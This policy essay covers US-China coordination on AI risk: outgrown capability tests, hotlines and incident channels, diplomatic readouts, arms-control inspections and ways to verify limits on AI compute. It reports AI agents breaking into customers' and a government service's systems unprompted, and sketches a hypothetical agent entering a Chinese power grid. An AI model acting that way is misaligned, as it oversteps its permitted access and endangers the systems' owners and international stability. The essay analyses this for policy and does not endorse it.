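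### Tests that models outgrow

A threshold is also useless if the test can't measure that high. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. METR had to add longer tasks to keep up.

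At that rate, the length of the tasks models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. A test whose hardest tasks are ten times too long for today's models will be too easy in about twelve months. If two governments spend six months negotiating a threshold, models will be able to complete tasks about three times as long by the time the governments sign. A model that can just complete the test's hardest tasks gets the same score as one that can complete much longer tasks.

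Longer tasks are only part of the answer, because much of what researchers do can't be checked automatically. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that they still lacked some of the judgment needed to fully automate research. But a threshold based on the design test would be harder to share, because the result depends on the opinions of METR's staff, and other experts might have found some of the designs useful.

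One way around the problem is to measure how AI affects the speed of a company's progress, as METR did at Anthropic, because speed has no maximum score. But such measurements raise the same disputes about baselines and causes that made a factor of two so hard to interpret, and outsiders can't make them without access to confidential records.

Rivals can also agree on testing methods through ongoing discussion. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop shared practices with companies and experts from other governments. These practices could later inform formal standards, though the institute doesn't intend to impose requirements. Regular meetings could still give rivals common knowledge of which tests are current, provided that Chinese developers accept the same tests.

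Companies could also agree in advance on what to do when a test can no longer show that a model is below a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Rivals could adopt the same rule and let one auditor announce when it can no longer show that models are below the threshold. The announcement would have a clear date and reach every company at the same time. But because capabilities are growing so fast, the auditor might have to make it often, and companies that expected frequent pauses would be less willing to sign the agreement.

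## Hotlines and government dialogues

An auditor's announcement reaches every rival at once, but governments sometimes need to tell a rival something they would not say in public. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union withdrew its own from Cuba. His brother Robert gave the promise to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on condition that it stay secret. A public promise would have been difficult because Turkey would have felt betrayed. When Nikita Khrushchev sent a letter that put the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back. Each government still knew of the promise and knew that the other did, and the American missiles were out of Turkey by the end of April 1963.

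A private channel also lets a government admit an embarrassing accident, share technical details that would help criminals if published, or try out an offer it can drop if the other side refuses. But only the people in the conversation gain common knowledge of what they said. Two governments can't reassure a third country or a dozen companies this way, and a leader who breaks a secret promise escapes the public embarrassment that helps hold companies to their pledges.

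### Delivery, acknowledgement and meaning

A private message has to arrive, the sender has to learn that it arrived, and both sides have to understand it the same way. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed.

In January 1995 a research rocket took off from northern Norway, and Russian radar crews thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the crews. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case from which he could order a nuclear strike, and several minutes went by before it was clear that the rocket was heading out to sea.

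A sender who hears nothing back can't tell whether the message was lost or the receiver refused to answer. A simple rule can help, under which the receiver sends one receipt and nobody expects a reply to it. Adding more and more confirmations doesn't help, as the electronic mail game showed. Misunderstandings are harder to fix with a rule, because both sides might fail to notice them.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

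The Cuban missile crisis showed both governments how slowly they communicated. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by Western Union messenger, and Ambassador Dobrynin recalled praying that the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way (quoted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Khrushchev used Radio Moscow to announce that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because a broadcast was faster than diplomatic mail.

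The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963. It used teleprinters because people can easily mishear speech and interpreters have little time to think during a call. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. Operators took turns testing the line every hour, so each government knew that the equipment worked and that somebody was at the other end.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, opened the exchange on the first morning, and the two sides sent about 20 messages in six days. American operators had asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin and were told to use "Comrade Kosygin", so President Johnson's first message began that way. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, later told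 an American diplomat that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

On the fourth day Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew. American carrier aircraft set off toward the ship, which also took them toward the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that they were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform the proper parties. About an hour later Kosygin answered that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Johnson then knew that Kosygin had received, understood and acted on his message.

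The line also carried threats. Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel didn't halt its advance in Syria. Johnson sent a calm reply but also moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast, expecting the Soviets to notice. In 1979 President Carter used the line to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, but Carter didn't believe him.

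### Forms instead of phone calls

In 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The hotline remained for leaders, while the centers handled routine notices, with staff on duty day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it test-launches a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area.

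The centers use formats that both sides agreed on in advance. The sender fills in blanks instead of composing sentences or deciding how to address a foreign leader, and the receiver checks the entries against a copy of the form in its own language.

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty, most of them about weapons that inspectors could also check. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In 2013 the two governments had also agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to pass on questions about cyberattacks, and the Obama administration used this route in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.

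### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. President Clinton, who wanted to apologize for the bombing, didn't get through to Jiang Zemin for about a week.

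The military line went unused in 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China hadn't formally suspended the line, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several other military dialogues, which Karson and Koh think made the line unusable in practice. Even in quiet times, either side has to request a call 48 hours ahead.

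Beijing has sometimes answered hotline calls from Washington. Ruhl cites reports that General Mark Milley used the line in 2020 to calm Chinese officers who feared a surprise American attack. Milley allegedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. China also gave Washington some advance notice before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

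Routine notices fare better than crisis calls partly because a duty officer can send one without asking anybody. A leader who takes a crisis call needs a position first, and the government may not have one in the first hours. A government can also gain by refusing a call. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, China's silence showed anger, and accepting an apology quickly would have looked weak at home. By contrast, a government that stops announcing its missile tests gains very little and may stop receiving the other side's announcements. Some Chinese officers also object to crisis lines, comparing them to seat belts that encourage the Americans to drive faster near China's coast.

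The comparison favors routine notices, though, because they are easy messages to send, such as notice of a scheduled test launch that angers nobody. Moscow and Washington had tested their line every hour for almost four years before the 1967 war, so they had already worked out the equipment, the staffing and most of the wording. But both governments wanted to talk because they had come close to nuclear war in 1962, not because they had practiced. A Chinese-American AI channel could therefore work flawlessly in ordinary weeks and still go unused during a dispute over Taiwan.

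### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

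That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the Geneva channel didn't survive the change of American administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

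Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again to hold talks on AI, but accounts of the agreement differed. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump mentioned "guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, with discussions to begin within four to eight weeks.

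The US-China talks on AI took four months to begin. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted consultant Paul Triolo, who expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI and doesn't name a topic. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

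Xi then came to Washington, and on the day of the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. Three days after that, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). A president can want warnings of accidents and still reject joint rules. But a Chinese official trying to judge whether the United States might ever accept a pause would probably give more weight to Trump's later remark than to the joint announcement.

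### Comparing the two governments' accounts

A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting with another government. Readers can compare the American readout from September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

This comparison relies on interviews for the American account of the November 19 Shenzhen meeting. Trump spoke to NBC, as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent spoke to CNBC a day later, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout appears in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

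| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Who reported an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing dialogue (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", on risks and benefits | Both |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Both |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both |
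| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; the text uses "AI" throughout | United States only |
| Guardrails (November) | Both leaders favor "at least minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned; Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks | United States only |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must take part, and AI must not launch major operations alone | Not mentioned; Xi said AI must always remain under human control | United States only |

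Only the dialogue, its next date and the incident channel appear in both governments' accounts. Since each government published these commitments in its own name, neither can easily deny them, and each can assume that the other's officials have read them. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries are to conclude as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both sides announced faster work on military crisis communication, but attributes the memorandum to the Chinese readout.

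The items that appear only in the American account may still be genuine. Leaders often agree on things that one side prefers not to publish, and Xi's remark about human control is close to what Bessent described. But a Chinese colonel who reads only the Chinese readout won't learn of any rule about major military operations, so an American planner can't count on the colonel to follow one. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it. Both leaders favor guardrails, but neither has described them, and Trump told NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of what the minimum would be.

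The difference in names may be trivial in practice, but it could confuse officials about which incidents to report. Trump uses the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, but researchers use "superintelligence" for a much smaller category than AI. If an ordinary coding agent broke into a hospital's computers, an official who read the American term in the researchers' sense might decide that this was an AI incident but not an SI incident, and so not report it. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen uses the words "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump said.

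### Did the November exchange take place?

The answer depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the September wording to refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, where they did discuss AI. However, Bessent had said on November 10 that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November or a result from one. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

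The governments also had not explained how the incident channel would work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had raised similar questions in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting included no answers. Officials may have settled some of this in private, which would be enough for the channel to function. But developers would then have no way of knowing which of their accidents Washington might report to Beijing.

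The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On September 28 a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The governments would have to resolve this disagreement to negotiate a pause, but not to maintain a narrow channel for accidents.

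### Designs for an incident channel

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a voluntary channel between American and Chinese civilian agencies. The State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests companies' models. The foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh chose civilian agencies because political disputes tend to interrupt military contacts first.

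The proposal defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. The channel would carry technical facts but no accusations or intelligence, and officials would keep it working through regular exchanges between emergencies.

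They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. That makes sense politically, but at the start of an incident the victim often can't tell whether an act is hostile. The channel would be most useful then, so its rules would have to let a government send a notice or a question before anyone knows the cause.

Ruhl wants the hotline to cover military systems as well. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Chinese military might mistake its movements for an attack. His model is the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. He would also have governments give each other advance notice of large AI training runs. Of all the proposals, advance notice is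 the most directly relevant to a pause, because each government would come to expect it, and an unannounced run, if discovered, would stand out.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before a crisis comes. The institute's CATALINK project aims for a communications system sturdy enough to keep working during a conflict.

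Officials also need a place to agree on what a channel's messages mean. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterward. They model it on the two navies' regular consultations on safety at sea, and argue that such meetings last when they are frequent, narrow and useful to both sides. A weakness of this model is that those consultations were among the talks that China cancelled after Pelosi's visit.

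### An intrusion that might be an attack

American companies' AI agents have already broken into systems without being told to. KSL reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases involving customers' systems, and EconoTimes describes an OpenAI model that entered closed parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If that system had belonged to a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation.

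Suppose an American company tells an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network, and the agent gets into the control computers of a Chinese electricity grid. The company notices at 2:00 and alerts Washington. The exchange might then go as follows.

1. At 2:40 Washington sends a notice on an agreed form. It gives the time, the type of system, the network addresses the agent is using, whether it is still running and how to block it. The box for the cause says "unintended, under investigation".
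2. At 2:50 Beijing's duty officer sends a receipt. By prior agreement, a receipt doesn't accept the explanation, so the officer needs nobody's permission. Washington now knows that the people on duty have the addresses.
3. At 3:15 Washington reports that the company has shut the agent down, and asks Beijing to confirm that the activity has stopped.
4. At 3:40 Beijing answers that it has stopped at four of the five addresses and continues at the fifth.
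5. At 4:30 Washington replies that it doesn't know what is operating at the fifth address. The form needs a box for this answer. An official who could choose only between "ours" and "not ours" might guess, and a wrong guess would discredit everything sent before.
6. At 7:00 the company finds a second copy of the agent and stops it. Both sides record the incident as closed and set a date to review it.

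The first message does the most to persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker would be reluctant to send it. A government that had broken into a power grid on purpose would lose its access by handing over the addresses. It would lose nothing by sending a bare denial, so it would send one as readily as an innocent government would. The figures below are invented and assume that Beijing initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely.

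| What Beijing receives | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this in an attack | Beijing's new estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice with addresses | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Denial, after Beijing asks | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Silence, on a line that Washington usually answers | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Silence, on a line that Washington often ignores | 60% | 70% | 46% |

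The last two rows show a drawback of reliability. Once Beijing is used to prompt answers, silence becomes alarming, so a government that opens a channel and then leaves the night shift unstaffed could be worse off than one that never opened it. An attacker might also exploit the trust built up through honest notices by reporting a decoy intrusion to hide a real one. If attackers sent early notices 30 percent of the time instead of 5, Beijing's estimate in the first row would fall from 92 percent to 67.

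Washington also has to know about the incident before it can report it. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has good domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents. If the company waits three days to call the government, Beijing will discover the agent first and ask about it, and Washington will honestly give the nearly worthless denial in the second row.

The same kind of form could help two countries keep to a pause. If a paused data center suddenly drew full power because engineers were testing its cooling, a notice sent the day before would make a false alarm less likely. The notice wouldn't prove that the engineers were only testing the cooling.

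### Unofficial talks and shared terms

Officials are often reluctant to discuss definitions with a rival because any wording may look like a concession. Academics and retired officials can meet to try out wordings without binding anyone. Diplomats call such meetings Track II, as opposed to official Track I talks.

The Cold War offers a slow but encouraging example. In the 1960s, American strategists came to believe that missile defenses were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained this to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin was indignant that anyone could object to defense. Scientists from both countries had already been debating the point at unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, and they continued to do so. Five years later, the two governments signed a treaty limiting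 missile defenses. The scientists deserve only part of the credit, because the expense of the defenses also helped bring about the treaty.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, and its participants published a first set of agreed AI terms in 2024. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), one American participant says that the two sides share interests but don't trust each other, and that political tension has constantly hindered the dialogue. Leading scientists from China and Western countries also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a 2024 statement from Beijing, which Ruhl quotes, they warned that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes.

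Such a statement makes the signatories' shared fear common knowledge among them, but not between their governments. An American official may know that a Tsinghua professor accepts a certain definition of an AI incident without knowing whether anyone at the Cyberspace Administration accepts it or has read it. The experts' wording becomes common knowledge between the governments when both print it on the form that their duty officers fill in.

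## Inspections and technical verification

A government's notice that engineers are only testing the cooling at a paused data center is more convincing if a rival government can check it. The rival can look in secret, using satellites, intercepted messages or informers, or send inspectors whom the host has agreed to admit. Both methods may uncover the truth, but when the surveillance is secret, a government that is keeping its promise can't tell whether its rival has noticed. When inspectors and their hosts look at the same machines together, each side knows what the other has seen.

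In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. By September 1961 American satellite photographs had calmed fears in Washington by showing that he had very few. Khrushchev couldn't tell how much the Americans had learned until October, when Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States was well ahead and knew it.

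### Permission to watch

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defenses. Neither would admit inspectors, so each relied on its own satellites and other equipment, which the agreements called "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment and not to hide weapons from it deliberately. It became common knowledge between the two governments that both were watching and that both accepted this, but each kept secret what it had seen. The American government didn't publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

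The agreements also led to a Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva. A government that saw something odd could ask about it there without making a public accusation. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet side complained that large shelters over American missile silos hid the work underneath from its satellites. The Americans answered that the shelters kept the weather out, but in 1977 they shrank them by almost half.

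The commission couldn't settle a dispute when one side denied the facts. From 1983, American officials complained about a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, a type that the missile-defense treaty allowed only on a country's borders. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space and didn't admit the violation until 1989.

### Counting missiles together

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

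The two sides began by exchanging lists of their missiles and their locations. In the summer of 1988, each had 60 days to check the other's list by visiting the sites. American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Soviet Union had many more sites to inspect.

Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, led a team to Kapustin Yar, east of Volgograd, to watch the elimination of the SS-20. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls that the hosts had opened both ends of the missile's canister so that his inspectors could measure what was inside. The last SS-20 launchers were eliminated in May 1991, and the American team chief signed a report certifying it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States sent 129 teams to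 watch eliminations in the treaty's first three years.

American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, that resembled it. They watched the factory's gate and could measure what came out, X-ray containers big enough to hold an SS-20, and look inside a few of them each year, but they had no right to walk around the production line. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the American posting as a 13-year mission.

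The treaty turned satellite photography into a kind of joint inspection. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask a Soviet base for mobile SS-25s to open the roofs of its missile shelters and roll the missiles into the open. The base had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in view for another twelve, so Soviet officers knew when the Americans were looking and what they could see.

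INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, citing secret intelligence that it described only in outline. Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers what it said was the missile, but the Americans stayed away, and the treaty collapsed that August. With the inspections over, the two governments had no routine way to examine the evidence together, although the old inspections might not have caught this missile, which didn't come from Votkinsk.

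### New START with and without inspectors

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited weapons without banning them, and a limit is harder to check than a ban. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

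Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared their weapon totals twice a year and notified the other when they moved or retired a weapon. Up to ten times a year, each side's inspectors could also arrive at a missile or submarine base at short notice. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each side could also make eight visits a year to other sites. Slides on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee website show the American and Russian team chiefs signing an inspection report together.

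In 2011 both sides used all 18 of their visits, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Arms Control Association reports that by February 2018 the two sides had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications.

The ten missiles inspected each year were a small sample of several hundred. If a tenth of Russia's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one missile in a hundred had carried extras, the chance would have been about 10 percent. Inspections were therefore much better at exposing large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. They also worked partly because both sides expected them. Edward Warner, who represented the Defense Secretary in the negotiations, told senators that "each side knows the other will have a significant capability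 to uncover discrepancies" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

The system then broke down in stages. The two governments agreed to stop inspections during the Covid pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused an American attempt to resume them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States soon did the same.

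| Period | What the two sides shared | What Washington could say about Russia's warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to early 2020 | Declarations, notifications and inspections | Inspectors had checked samples of Russia's figures |
| 2020 to February 2023 | Declarations and notifications | Russia had declared a number, but nobody was checking it on site |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | Almost nothing | Russia had made no large breach, but might have made a small one |
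| Since February 5, 2026 | Almost nothing | There is no longer a limit to check |

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment rested on satellites and similar means. Russia insisted that it was keeping to the limits, but when American officials raised their concern, it declined to discuss the matter or provide information. The treaty had a private commission for such questions, which was supposed to meet twice a year, but Russia refused to convene it.

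The missing inspections evidently weren't needed to prevent a large buildup. Both countries had planned their forces around the treaty's limits, a few extra warheads would have gained Russia almost nothing, and satellites would probably have detected a few hundred. AI developers can't count on any of these conditions. A short lead in AI may be worth far more than a few extra warheads, and satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers.

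In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but he let the treaty expire on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says the offer was turned down and no negotiations had begun by December. At Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree to any limits or inspections.

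*The Aftermath* considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory anytime soon. It suggests that governments cooperate to make satellite monitoring more informative, as SS-25 missile bases did by opening their roofs. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same political obstacle, and satellites would be less able to make up for the lack of inspections.

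### What an AI inspection would have to show

To verify a pause in training, or a limit on it, a rival has to know how much computing power exists, where it is and what it is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each side's account of its declared computing is true, and that the account omits no large amount of computing. The paper is concerned with projects that use thousands of specialized chips for months, so inspectors could leave smaller users alone.

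New chips are the easiest thing to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, another manufactures almost all the leading chips, and three make the special memory those chips need. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves one of a handful of factories and follow it to a registered data center.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centers, limited to large sites and public sources, covered only 15 percent of the chips. Inspectors with access to company records could account for many more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect undeclared computing to be the weakest point of any agreement, and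 it will get weaker as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to produce dangerous models.

It is harder to verify what a chip is used for than where it is, because the same chip can train a model or answer customers' questions. A pause that switched every chip off would be fairly easy to check, since a data center without power can't compute, but it would cut off more than a billion people who use AI. A pause that stopped only the training of larger models would be much less disruptive but would require much closer inspection.

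A country that kept to a limit on computing could still improve its AI by developing better algorithms, so a lasting pause might also have to restrict some research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a rule, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher adds that some aren't ready and that others may prove undesirable.

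### Six ways of checking

No single method answers all these questions, so most proposals combine several. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | How many there are, and whether they stay there | Usable now | Reveals the size and location of sites |
| Rerunning recorded work | Whether chips did what the operator said | Needs more research and a computing center that both sides trust | Could expose code, data and models |
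| Monitoring network traffic and power | Whether activity fits the operator's records | Needs development and testing | Depends on how much the devices record |
| Functions built into chips | Where a chip is, and what it has run | Has unsolved security problems | Low if the functions work as designed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any kind of violation | Usable now, but nobody knows how well it would work | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets |
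| Resident evaluators | Plans, unreleased models and daily practice | In early use at a company | High, because evaluators see so much |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that such visits are possible now but warns that they are labor-intensive and can't be continuous. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for continuous verification at declared data centers.

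Inspectors can check a developer's records of chip use by rerunning some of the recorded work. Suppose Birch declares a site with 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Birch reports that 6.6 million went to answering customers, 0.4 million to small experiments that the agreement allows, and 0.2 million to idle time and repairs. The smallest prohibited training run would take 2 million. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the recorded programs on the same data and compare the results. If this confirms the records to within 5 percent of the total, at most 0.36 million chip-hours are in doubt. Adding the idle and repair time brings this to 0.56 million, far too little for a prohibited run. However, the inspectors would have to add up the doubtful hours for all of Birch's sites.

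To rerun the work, inspectors need Birch's programs and possibly its models, which Birch most wants to hide from Alder. Scher and Thiergart suggest a separate computing center that both sides have examined closely enough to trust with their secrets, but they call this "a tall order". The two sides would also have to agree on how closely the results must match, because the same AI program can give slightly different results each time it runs.

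**Monitoring.** Devices outside the chips could record the data passing between them or measure their power use, and inspectors could compare this with the operator's records. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in fitting such devices to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a group of computers, at the link that connects them to the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. It would no longer match if somebody altered the data afterward, so an operator couldn't revise its records undetected. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it supplies only raw evidence, and other methods still have to establish what the computers were doing.

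A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in several places, because the time each answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. This would require no site visits and might reveal only a general location. But the chip's report is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the chip, and Baker and colleagues say the security problems are severe. The Chinese government might also suspect that a chip designed in California reported more than the agreement required.

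A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. If 200 employees know about a prohibited training run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it during the year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one does. This assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful if they all fear the same security service. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews simple and well established but don't know how effective they would be.

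A whistleblower who secretly contacts Alder's government gives it private knowledge, as a satellite does. The existence of the whistleblower program can still be common knowledge. If everyone at both companies knows how to report a violation safely, each company knows that its rival runs the same risk of exposure.

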